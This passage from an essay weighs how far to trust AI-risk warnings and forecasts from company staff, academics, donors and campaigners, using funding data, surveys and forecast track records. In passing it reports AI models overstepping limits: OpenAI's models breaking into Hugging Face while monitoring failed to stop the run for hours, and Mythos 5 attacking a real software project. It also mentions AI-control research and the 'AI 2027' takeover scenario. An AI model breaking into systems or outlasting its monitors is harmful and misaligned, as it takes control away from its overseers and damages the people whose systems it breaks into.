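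Robinson had supervised the safety reports for 12 model launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for handling catastrophic risks. He is the most informative of these witnesses, partly because he joined in 2023 as a sceptic of both the boosters and the doomsayers, and came to think that he could not rule out the arguments that AI might be catastrophic. Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *Oh Hey, More AI Stuff*, had been looking for a narrator like that, but he also noted that it is hard to work somewhere for three years without absorbing its assumptions.

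A change of mind is better evidence than an opinion that someone brought to the job, but we are more likely to hear from employees who became more worried. Those who arrived frightened and grew calmer have less reason to resign or write an essay. To know whether working at OpenAI tends to frighten people, we would need to count the changes in both directions.

Robinson also has a stake in his diagnosis. He blamed OpenAI's culture more than any missing rule (The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026)), an explanation that does not fault the rules he had helped to write. He may still be right, since an organisation can ignore a sound framework. He proposed copying aviation and nuclear power, with several layers of safeguards so that one human error does not lead to disaster, according to Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants*.

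### What news coverage adds

Editors then choose which of the people who speak to cover. Suppose that newspapers report half of the public warnings in the example and 5% of the contented farewells. The alarmed share would rise from 93% of the leavers who speak publicly to 99% of those who appear in newspapers.

In one week of February 2026, Sharma and Hitzig announced their exits with warnings, while two co-founders of xAI, Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, left with amicable farewells (Tech Brew, 2026). Half of xAI's founders had left by then, but the warnings dominated the week's coverage. Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* did report, in a paragraph labelled "Reality check" below the resignations, that most people at these companies remained confident they could steer the technology without great damage.

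Reporters can sympathize with the people they cover. Platformer's columnist, writing about the 2024 whistleblowers, admitted to being "naturally sympathetic" to insiders who warn about problems that haven't happened yet, because journalists often do the same. Coverage also repeats old warnings. When the safety researcher Steven Adler spoke out in January 2025 about leaving OpenAI, Fortune quoted Leike's words from the previous May and Kokotajlo's from that August.

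The order in which people speak matters too. In *The Lemoine Effect*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm first, too early, and that the public then learns to dismiss it. They name the effect after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom many people ridiculed in 2022 for saying that a chatbot was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares want the public to be alarmed about superintelligent AI, which they argue would kill everyone, and the theory conveniently explains why people ignored earlier warnings. But even without the theory, if staff have different thresholds for speaking, the first to speak will usually have the lowest, and a warning from someone who held back for years deserves more weight than one from someone who is always worried.

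### What leavers gain and what they forget

Former employees no longer have the same interests as current staff, but they have new ones. Leike joined Anthropic less than two weeks after criticising OpenAI, so his statement helped a company he may already have been planning to join. His criticism also concerned the standing of his own team, to which OpenAI had promised 20% of its computing power. Neither fact makes the criticism false, but someone moving to a rival can be expected to fault the old employer more than the industry. Jacob Coxon, however, criticised both of his former employers, and Robinson criticised AI companies in general, which helps no competitor.

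Anthropic's founders are the extreme case among people who left and warned. According to Gold and colleagues, they left OpenAI because they doubted its approach to safety. They could not have known then that leaving would make them rich. Their account of why they left has since become part of how Anthropic presents itself, so what they wrote at the time is better evidence of their reasons than what they say now.

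People who leave and turn to writing or campaigning depend on readers or donors, who may lose interest if the warnings soften. Someone who has built a career on a warning also finds that warning harder to withdraw. It therefore helps to compare what people say years later with what they said when they left. A claim that has grown more dramatic without new evidence deserves less weight.

After Robinson's essay, some people online demanded that everyone who resigns from an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how many shares they hold and how many they have sold. Disclosure would help, though perhaps not in the way these critics expected. People who still hold shares lose money if their warnings frighten investors, so a large holding makes a warning more credible. Hinton had invested in Cohere, which sells AI models and whose chief executive, Aidan Gomez, dismissed talk of extinction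 as fearmongering "detached from the reality" of what the models could do. Hinton was therefore warning against his own financial interest, though the amount was probably too small to matter to him.

Money also affects when people leave. Axios observed that most earlier safety resignations came after years of work, and presumably after the employees' shares had vested. Anthropic's staff will be free to sell many more of their shares in 2027, so more people will probably leave that year whether or not its models have become more dangerous, and some will issue warnings as they go. A rise in resignations that year will therefore be weak evidence that the risk has risen.

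Former employees' knowledge of a company starts to go out of date when they leave. Since Leike resigned, OpenAI has dissolved three teams, according to The Next Web: his own, the AGI Readiness team that Brundage led, and the Mission Alignment team that succeeded Leike's. The closures fit Leike's complaint, but he cannot know from his own experience how the company handles safety now. Kokotajlo acknowledged in 2024 that some of the remaining researchers had moved to teams where they could do similar work.

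Some of what former employees know goes out of date faster than the rest. Their knowledge of a 2023 model is of little use for judging one in 2026, but what they learned about how Altman deals with disagreement may still hold, because he still runs the company.

### Opinions and events

Selection distorts counts of opinion much more than reports of particular events. Suppose a listener gives a 10% chance that a company's staff ignored a safety alarm, and that ten worried former employees speak publicly about the company. Some of them will call it reckless whether or not anybody ignored the alarm, so that opinion has a likelihood ratio of about 1. Inventing an ignored alarm is riskier, because company records and former colleagues can contradict the story. If each of the ten would report the event with probability 0.5 if it happened and 0.01 if it didn't, the chance of hearing at least one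 report is 99.9% if it happened and 9.6% if it didn't. The likelihood ratio is about 10, which raises the listener's estimate from 10% to about 54%. A report from a single witness named in advance would have had a ratio of 50, so selection has weakened the evidence without making it worthless.

Robinson wrote in his essay that OpenAI tightened its safeguards after its models' break-in at Hugging Face, and that the safeguards soon failed again. Monitoring software raised an alarm, but nothing shut the model down automatically, and two and a half hours passed before anyone stopped the run, according to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a lurid Chinese account of the essay. OpenAI can check the time in its records. According to The News International, the company replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices, which neither confirms nor denies the delay. If OpenAI could refute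 so exact a claim, it would have good reason to do so, so its general answer makes the claim somewhat more likely to be true.

Robinson is unusual among OpenAI's staff. That doesn't affect whether the delay lasted two and a half hours, but it does affect which events the public hears about. Worried employees are more likely to remember, and resign over, an alarm that failed than one that worked. To judge how well OpenAI's monitoring performs, a reader would need to know how many alarms it raised that year and how long staff took to respond to each.

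## What interests do academics and outside critics have?

Readers unsure how far to trust a company's current and former staff may turn to people who have never worked there. Few professors or campaigners hold AI company shares worth millions, but someone funds their research or campaigns, and most have staked their reputations on one view of AI.

### Company money in universities

Abdalla and Abdalla (2020), in *The Grey Hoodie Project*, compared technology companies' support for universities with the tobacco industry's. They looked up the 267 research professors of computer science at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52%) had at some point received a grant or award from one of 14 large technology companies. When they also counted student funding and past jobs, the figure rose to 125 out of 148 (84%). Among professors who had published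 on the ethics of AI, the same broader count gave 32 out of 33.

The 52% leaves out the 118 professors whose websites gave too little information about their grants. If none of them had received company money, the share would be 29%, and if all of them had, it would be 73%. The wider measure also counts a summer internship twenty years ago the same as a current grant. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that the companies set out to influence anyone. Lawsuits exposed the tobacco companies' intentions, but none had done so for technology companies.

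Gnewuch and Ruas (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, examined about 49,800 papers from ten leading AI conferences. The share that acknowledged company funding rose from under 2% in 2015 to 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022, the last year in their data. Between 2018 and 2022, public and non-profit funders paid for about 51% of papers, compared with 10% for companies. But about 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, compared with 4% of papers with other funding and 2% of papers with none.

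*Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) counts authors' employers, because acknowledgements miss people who draw a company salary. Of 58,687 papers on natural language processing, 28% had at least one author from a company, and by 2024 the share was more than a third. Companies wrote only a tenth of the papers with a company author alone. The rest were joint work, mostly with universities. The field's main conferences do not make authors declare conflicts of interest, although academic journals ask them to.

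Some professors also run companies. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) points out that a well-known academic article on AI policy did not disclose the business ties of five of its seventeen authors. The five included a vice president at Meta and co-founders of the AI firms Databricks and World Labs, all companies that future rules might affect. Research on social media, a neighbouring field, has a similar problem. According to *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), only one in five prominent papers declares a tie to industry, though probably only one in five has no such ties among its authors, reviewers and editors.

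These studies measure how common the ties are, but none compares what funded and unfunded researchers conclude about the dangers of AI, as Barnes and Bero did for passive smoking. There is somewhat better evidence that companies influence which questions get studied. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that company safety research concentrates on training and testing models before release and pays less attention to problems that appear in use, such as bias. Academics then build on that work. According to *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each attract far more citations than those from leading universities. Academics who have never taken company money may therefore still be working on questions that companies chose.

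Professors also depend on companies for more than grants. *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025) cites a figure that about 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into industry, so a supervisor who offends the large companies may harm students' prospects. Companies also supply computing power. Anthropic, for instance, offers researchers on rare genetic diseases up to $50,000 of free use of its models over six months, which a scientist might not think of as a conflict of interest. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers differ over whether to declare past funding, access to data or collaboration with a company.

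Technology companies consider funding relevant when judging their critics. Abdalla and Abdalla note that Google dismissed work by the Campaign for Accountability, a watchdog group, because Google's competitor Oracle had paid for it.

### Three prizewinners who disagree

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for their work on the neural networks behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could cause a catastrophe, but LeCun thinks this fear is unfounded.

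Hinton, who left Google in 2023, is an emeritus professor at Toronto. Bengio, a professor at the Université de Montréal, founded LawZero in 2025, a non-profit that tries to build AI with no goals of its own. LawZero started with about $30 million from donors including Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and started Advanced Machine Intelligence, a company that builds systems meant to learn how the physical world works. He remains a professor at New York University.

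Hinton, LeCun and Bengio would all have a tie to a large technology company by Abdalla and Abdalla's widest measure. Hinton worked for Google, LeCun worked for Facebook, and Bengio co-founded Element AI, a start-up on Abdalla and Abdalla's list. Because this measure puts all three in the same category, it can't explain why they disagree about AI risk.

Bengio and LeCun now have ventures that fit their opinions. Donors would have little reason to support Bengio's LawZero if AI were harmless. LeCun's investors are betting that today's chatbots will never reach human intelligence, which is also one of his reasons for thinking the danger remote. But both held these views before they started the ventures. Bengio signed the open letter asking for a pause in AI development in March 2023, and later that year LeCun was attacking the companies that warned of catastrophe. So the ventures' funding did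 not create their opinions, though it gives both men a reason to keep them.

Pride is harder to allow for. All three built their careers on this technology, and it must be painful to decide that their life's work might kill people. Hinton told The New York Times in 2023 that part of him regretted his. But pride could also push the other way, because inventing a technology that could end the world makes a person more important than inventing a merely useful one. A listener can't tell which feeling is stronger, so Hinton's pride is a poor reason to adjust his risk estimate up or down.

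In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that warnings about AI can't be a scheme to raise share prices, because experts without company affiliations are as worried as those with them. Alexander co-wrote *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI ends in disaster, so his reputation is also at stake. His argument is reasonable, but "unaffiliated" usually refers only to a researcher's current job. Many such researchers will have had company grants or internships, so their views are less independent of the industry than the word suggests.

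### Donors who share the fear

Most groups that warn of AI catastrophe sell nothing and depend on donations. The largest donor is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It mainly distributes the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, although Tuna told Stanford PACS, a university centre that studies philanthropy, that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025.

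Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its funding for AI safety and security at $168 million in 2024, $351 million in 2025 and an expected total of more than $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 alone, it committed $352 million. Its recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. It has also given Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may not be trustworthy, more than $70 million over two years. AI received about a third of the just over $1 billion that Coefficient Giving directed in 2025 across all its causes, including global health and farm animals (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*).

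In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, called these groups the "Doomer Industrial Complex". He argued that Americans distrust AI because donors have paid for propaganda against it. *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) sets out his evidence. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who maps these organisations, had counted more than $1 billion from a small circle of donors, including Moskovitz, Tallinn and the convicted cryptocurrency founder Sam Bankman-Fried, and called the movement top-down rather than grassroots. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of people in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

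Open Philanthropy replied that AI has enormous potential and unprecedented risks, and that it supports nonpartisan work on managing them. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism (the movement to which many of these donors belong), told Roytburg that most people worry about job losses, cheating and bias, not the fears the billionaires talk about. If donors had manufactured public opinion, one would expect the public to repeat the donors' arguments. The poll is also weak evidence, because China differs from the United States in many ways besides its philanthropy.

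The accusation became more personal after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026. Goertzel (2026), in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, accepts that Coxon's fear is sincere but claims that he belonged to this network before joining any AI company, and that the network helped to stage the announcement of his resignation. Goertzel has spent decades trying to build human-level AI, so he is not a neutral judge. His claim about Coxon's history would still matter if true, because a fear that Coxon brought to the job would reveal less about the company than one he acquired there. In October, a student newspaper, The Stanford Review, published *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026), which alleged a premeditated campaign for a government-imposed slowdown, run through political committees, charities and research groups.

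After Sacks and an OpenAI executive questioned the motives of AI safety groups, the groups called such attacks intimidation (Zeff (2025), *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates*). Tyler Johnston, whose watchdog group criticises OpenAI, argues that industry insiders and political groups are themselves promoting the story of a paid conspiracy (Johnston (2026), *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*). Johnston grants that many well-funded groups are trying to spread their message about AI risk and that any powerful interest deserves scepticism.

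Coefficient Giving has believed for about a decade that AI might be extremely dangerous, and it tends to fund people who agree. This can distort what the public hears without changing anyone's mind, because the grants let worried researchers work on AI risk full time while unworried ones do something else. Agreement among ten groups with the same donor is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among ten groups that reached their views separately, much as the guru and followers in Goldman's example count for little more than the guru alone. This is much less of a problem for findings that others can check, such as test results from Redwood or Epoch AI, than for opinions.

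Some donors' fortunes also depend on AI companies. Tallinn is a leading investor in Anthropic, and the company's founders have pledged to give away most of their shares. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports an estimate that the Anthropic and OpenAI share offerings will create $370 billion in new charitable assets. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, told Smith that his organisation is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". But The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI now depends partly on the valuations of the companies under scrutiny. A watchdog funded by Anthropic shares has a reason to criticise the industry in general more readily than Anthropic itself.

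Writers and campaigners have an interest in standing by their past statements. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares called their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a title that makes it hard to change their minds later. Yudkowsky had by then been warning about AI for some twenty years, and had made little money from it for most of that time. His persistence is good evidence that he is sincere, but it also means that listeners learn almost nothing new from another warning.

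### Critics who think the danger overstated

Researchers who study the harms AI does now have the least money of any group in the debate. Timnit Gebru's Distributed AI Research Institute started in 2021 with $3.7 million from charitable foundations, about 1% of what Coefficient Giving committed to AI safety in August 2026. *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI* (Greenwood, 2026) satirizes this imbalance by imagining a country that ignores aviation engineers and pays new graduates to worry about superintelligent dogs flying drones into people.

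These critics compete with the catastrophe groups for grants and lawmakers' time, so they gain if people stop taking extinction risk seriously. They also have careers to protect. The linguist Emily Bender co-wrote a 2025 book called *The AI Con*, which would be as hard to retract as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Gebru lost a job at Google in a dispute over a critical paper, which gives Gebru a grievance but also shows a willingness to speak out despite the consequences. Their interests affect their claims about extinction more than their claims about bias, which other researchers can test on released products.

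Investors on the same side of the argument have far more money at risk. Marc Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of super PACs (committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections) that their firm helped launch in 2025. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The network advocates a single federal framework that would override stricter state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in a campaign finance tracker, puts its contributions at $80.8 million and its spending at $37.6 million. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reports that the network says it had raised more than $140 million by April, which would include money that its affiliates need not disclose. Meta has separate committees, two of which held a combined $65 million and had barely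 spent any of it, according to *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*.

The opposing network, Public First, supports tighter rules and is also funded largely by AI money. It had spent $23.3 million by October, according to Citation Needed's *Public First*. Its parent charity, Public First Action, said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026)). In July Anthropic (2026) doubled its own gift to $40 million, on condition that none of it is used to influence an election. Individuals at the company gave directly to the super PACs, including Dario Amodei ($1 million), the researcher Peter Lofgren ($999,900) and Jan Leike ($400,000). Staff of OpenAI and Google gave as well (Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026)), so some OpenAI employees are paying to oppose a network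 that their company's president finances.

Neither network is fully open about its donors. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, whereas Leading the Future's super PACs named their donors. The largest individual donor that Transformer could identify was an academic, Michael Cohen of Berkeley, who gave $500,000 because Leading the Future's spending worried him.

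The networks fought hardest over Alex Bores, a candidate in a Democratic primary in New York. Together they spent $21.3 million for and against him, out of $50.7 million in all the primaries (Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). The industry's money achieved little in November. Its biggest general election bet, in South Carolina, lost, as did most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported (Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White (2026)) found that most of the money AI and cryptocurrency committees spent in competitive races went to losers. Those results also count a little against Sacks's theory, since tens of millions of dollars on the industry's side did not make it popular.

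A super PAC exists to win elections, and it would run much the same advertisements however dangerous AI was. A listener should treat its claims about AI as claims by its donors. In both networks, those donors include leaders of frontier AI companies.

### How large these stakes are

The sums differ by a factor of hundreds of thousands, and some belong to one person while others pay for whole organisations.

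| Interest | Size | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| One Anthropic co-founder's shares at the offer price | About $19.9 billion | A high share price |
| An average Anthropic employee's shares and options | About $44 million | A high share price |
| Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments for 2026, across all recipients | Over $1 billion | Work on severe risks |
| Gifts to Leading the Future's super PACs | $80.8 million | Light federal rules |
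| Gifts to Public First Action by June 2026 | Over $80 million | Stricter rules |
| Anthropic's offer to a rare-disease researcher | Up to $50,000 of free use | Good relations with the company |

The total Coefficient Giving expects to commit to AI safety in 2026 is less than half a percent of the $232 billion in shares and options that Anthropic's employees held at the offer price. If only the size of a stake mattered, a listener would discount company staff's claims heavily and outsiders' claims hardly at all.

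How much a speaker would gain or lose by saying something different matters more than how rich they are. Suppose a campaigner earns $120,000 a year from a group that exists to prevent extinction, and decides that the risk is negligible. If they said so publicly, they could lose the job and most of their friends in the field. A researcher with $10 million in shares might lose $10,000 by giving a public warning, which is far less than the campaigner's job is worth. A professor known for dismissing the danger who comes to fear it would also have a lot to lose by saying so, although tenure protects their salary.

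### The price of distance

Academics and outside critics rarely see unreleased models or internal tests, and industry produced about 90% of notable AI models in 2024. Outsiders can still study released models, and much of the argument about extinction rests on public reasoning that requires no access to any model. But a professor with no conflict of interest may have no evidence about whether an unreleased model is dangerous.

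In an example with invented figures, a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an unreleased model has a serious fault. A professor working only from older, released models might warn of a fault with probability 0.3 if it exists and 0.2 if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 1.5, so the warning should raise the listener's estimate to 14%. A government tester who can examine the model might report a fault with probability 0.7 if it exists and 0.05 if it doesn't. That ratio is 14, so the report should raise the estimate from 10% to 61%. If the tester reports no fault, the estimate should fall to about 3%. Both speakers are equally honest, and the tester's report deserves more weight only because the tester can examine the model.

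Academics who want to study a company's AI systems closely generally have to ask the company for access. Abdalla and Abdalla thought that critical work was nearly impossible without access to systems that companies guard as trade secrets, so well-meaning researchers must accept a conflict of interest to do it. They proposed laws that would force companies to give unaffiliated academics access. Without such laws, academics who hope to be given access again have a reason not to offend the company.

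Access to AI models can help outside researchers find problems, as when the UK's AI Security Institute discovered and published Mythos 5's attack on a real software project. Taxpayers fund the institute, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money, but it does need the company's cooperation. That cooperation lapsed when Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without first submitting it to the institute.

Donor-funded groups can also get access to AI companies. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research as one of two main outside organisations to analyse the breach. Redwood's money comes from a donor who worries about AI, which makes it unlikely to play down what it finds. But OpenAI chose the investigators, and outsiders cannot tell whether it would have chosen ones it expected to be harsher.

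Good testers are scarce as well. Berger told Smith that government safety institutes have struggled to keep their staff, and the Resolution grant helps show why. Geoffrey Irving, who leads the new organisation, was previously chief scientist at the UK institute. A tester who expects their next job to come from a donor or an AI company has an interest in that employer's good opinion, even while working for the government.

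## Does an expert's employer predict their forecasts, or how accurate those are?

If employers' interests shape what people expect from AI, staff at AI companies should forecast faster progress than academics and policy analysts do. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, has run monthly surveys since June 2025 that let us check this. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report the first three in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*.

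The panel included 339 experts from four fields. The computer scientists were highly cited or had written top-rated conference papers, and the economists included prominent generalists and specialists in technology. The industry members had helped build leading models or worked for well-funded AI companies, and the policy members came from think tanks and research groups that lead the debate on AI. About 60 superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly on world events) and 1,400 members of the public answered the same questions. The institute ties panellists' pay to their accuracy, so shading a forecast to please an employer would lower their expected pay.

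The four groups of experts hardly differed. The institute compared each pair of groups on every question about the pace or impact of AI, and 32 of the 408 comparisons (7.8%) showed a statistically significant difference. Chance alone would produce about 20. The results don't support the common belief that economists doubt AI's progress while company staff talk it up. Individual experts disagreed far more than the groups did. A quarter of the experts gave AI more than an 81% chance of solving or helping to solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of seven famous mathematical problems) by 2040, and another quarter gave it less than a 30% chance.

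But the panel provides little evidence about frontier AI companies. Of its 76 industry members, only 20 worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or the chipmaker Nvidia. If those 20 gave forecasts 20 percentage points higher than the other 56, the industry average would rise by only about five points, which the institute could easily miss. Industry people were also the least willing to take part. Of the 1,640 on the institute's full list, 57 joined, compared with 96 of the 881 policy people. Murphy and colleagues adjusted their results for this and the main conclusions held, but such adjustments can't account for characteristics the institute couldn't observe, such as employees' private opinions.

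### Company leaders and their staff

Company leaders expected much faster progress than the panel did. In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that AI would increasingly likely surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. A month later Dario Amodei predicted systems "broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things" by 2026 or 2027. The panel's average expert expected only 23% of panellists to say, in 2030, that the world most resembled a "rapid" scenario in which AI outperforms any human software engineer and compresses years of research into days. The same expert expected 28% to choose a "slow" scenario, in which AI is a useful assistant and not much more. (These figures are forecasts of how the panel will vote, and the institute reworded its report after readers pointed out that it had presented them as probabilities.)

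Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind gave a longer forecast than Musk or Amodei. In August 2025 he thought human-level AI might be five to ten years away, possibly nearer five. Google funds his laboratory, whereas Musk and Amodei both had to attract outside investors. This is consistent with fundraising making forecasts shorter, but three people are far too few to establish it.

Ordinary staff at Anthropic also expect fast progress. In August 2026 the company put mostly the same questions to its employees and to the public. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026) found in *The AI expectations gap* that 91% of staff and 39% of US adults expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff and 5% of US workers thought AI would by then be able to do at least 80% of their current work. The survey covered 1,334 staff, about a quarter of the company, and 10,980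 adults, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study.

Part of this gap comes from experience. Among people who used AI at work, 59% of Anthropic's staff and 26% of the public said it had cut the time for some task to a quarter or less. Employees who watch AI do their own jobs have evidence that other workers lack, but they may generalise too readily from programming, where AI has been especially useful. The two groups reasoned alike about the economy, since in both, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment.

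The survey compares Anthropic staff with the general public, so it can't separate the effect of working for Anthropic from the effect of knowing a lot about AI. Asking a few hundred academics the same questions would help. Anthropic also published the results a month before its shares began trading, and it suits a company that sells AI to report that its staff expect enormous gains from the technology.

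Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from companies and academia in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. Interviews with 25 hand-picked people are only weak evidence, but they may explain why the larger panel showed so little difference between employers. Most of the panel's questions concern measurable trends such as electricity use, and people from different employers can agree on those while disagreeing about whether AI will soon start improving itself.

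### What surveys of researchers can show

AI Impacts has run the longest series of surveys, and it polls researchers who publish at the main AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 survey, which 2,778 people answered. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, 13 years earlier than the forecast from the 2022 survey. For the question of when every occupation would become fully automatable, the 50% date was 2116. Machines that beat humans at every task could presumably do every job, so most of that 69-year gap comes from the wording.

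In Grace and colleagues' survey, the share of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something similarly bad also varied with the question's wording, from 38% to 51%. For one version of the question, the median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. A headline can therefore report either 5% or 16% for the same question and the same respondents.

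University College London researchers asked a much looser question, "What worries you most about AI?", and got a different impression from more than 4,000 researchers in over 90 countries. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, from the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, answers "Our survey suggests not". But someone who gives extinction a 5% chance may still name misinformation or job losses as their biggest worry, since those look far more likely. The two surveys could both be right about the same person, and neither shows that the other sampled the wrong researchers.

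Who responds to a survey may matter as much as how its questions are worded. In the comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a summary of the 2023 results, one reader suspected that researchers who were unconcerned about AI risk had not opened the survey. Another replied that the largest measured differences in response were modest, with academics about 1.5 times as likely to answer as industry researchers. That reader guessed that if 40% of respondents were concerned, the true share might be 30% or 50%. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis (2026)* raises the opposite concern, that people who choose a career in AI may be unusually optimistic about its potential. Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that people underrate the method because they misunderstand it.

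Self-selection can have a large effect on a group's average forecast. Before an event at Harvard University, audience members answered an extinction question adapted from the 2023 survey. Their average was 50.5%, compared with the researchers' 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event (2026)* attributes the difference partly to who came. The questions were not identical and the event took place more than two years after the survey, so self-selection may not explain the whole difference.

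Few people in most of these samples work at frontier AI companies. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence (2026)* describes a study in which 272 experts ranked the dangers of AI. Of the 227 who gave their type of organisation, 102 worked at universities and nine at frontier AI companies. Each of those nine gave 11% of the group's answers, so if one person changed their mind, it would look like a shift in company opinion.

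Familiarity with particular ideas about AI risk may predict how worried experts are better than their employers do. Severin Field, the lead interviewer above, had earlier surveyed 111 AI experts, and published the results in 2025. Most (78%) agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek power and resources. Those least familiar with such ideas were the least concerned. The arguments may persuade people who read them, or people who find the danger implausible may not bother to read about it.

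### Whose forecasts came true

Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, compared forecasts from late 2024 onwards with what had happened by October 2026. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders mostly overestimated it a little.

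The table gives some of the forecasts. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests programming. METR's task-length measure is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that AI can complete 80% of the time.

| Subject | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score | Panel's median expert: 75% by 2030; median member of the public: 50% | 94% by September 2026 |
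| LiveCodeBench Pro score | Todd, well above average for every group: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Passed in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

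The revenue figures are annualised, meaning they show what a year would bring in at the current rate. All the misses in the table are in the same direction, and some are very large. By 2026, AI had already far exceeded the FrontierMath score that the median expert expected for 2030.

The biggest surprise was in mathematics. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 and published the results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Todd, the median researcher thought AI would not solve a major open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize Problems, on the equations that describe how fluids flow, in the month the results came out. Formal validation could take several years, but by October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had also thought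 a Millennium Prize solution unlikely, giving it a 7% chance by the end of 2027.

In July 2025, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google who invests in AI, was one of the few people to predict such progress. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, called the prediction "pure fantasy". A listener who ignored Schmidt because of his investments and trusted Marcus because he had none would have greatly underestimated that progress.

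Todd's rule for reading company leaders is that whatever they said would happen in six months took between six and 18 months. In March 2025, for example, Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Fifteen months later, the figure at Anthropic was more than 80%. His timing was well off, even at a company that is probably among those where AI writes the most code. But a listener who took "six months" to mean "a year or so" would have been much closer than one who dismissed the forecast.

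If leaders overestimate the speed of progress by a fairly steady amount, listeners can correct for it, as they would for a thermometer that always reads high. The correction would stop working if progress slowed.

### "AI 2027"

The most detailed forecast of fast AI progress came from people outside the companies. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024, published "AI 2027" with Scott Alexander and three others in April 2025. "AI 2027" tells a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and companies race ahead of their ability to control it. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone, and in the other, the leading company slows down in time.

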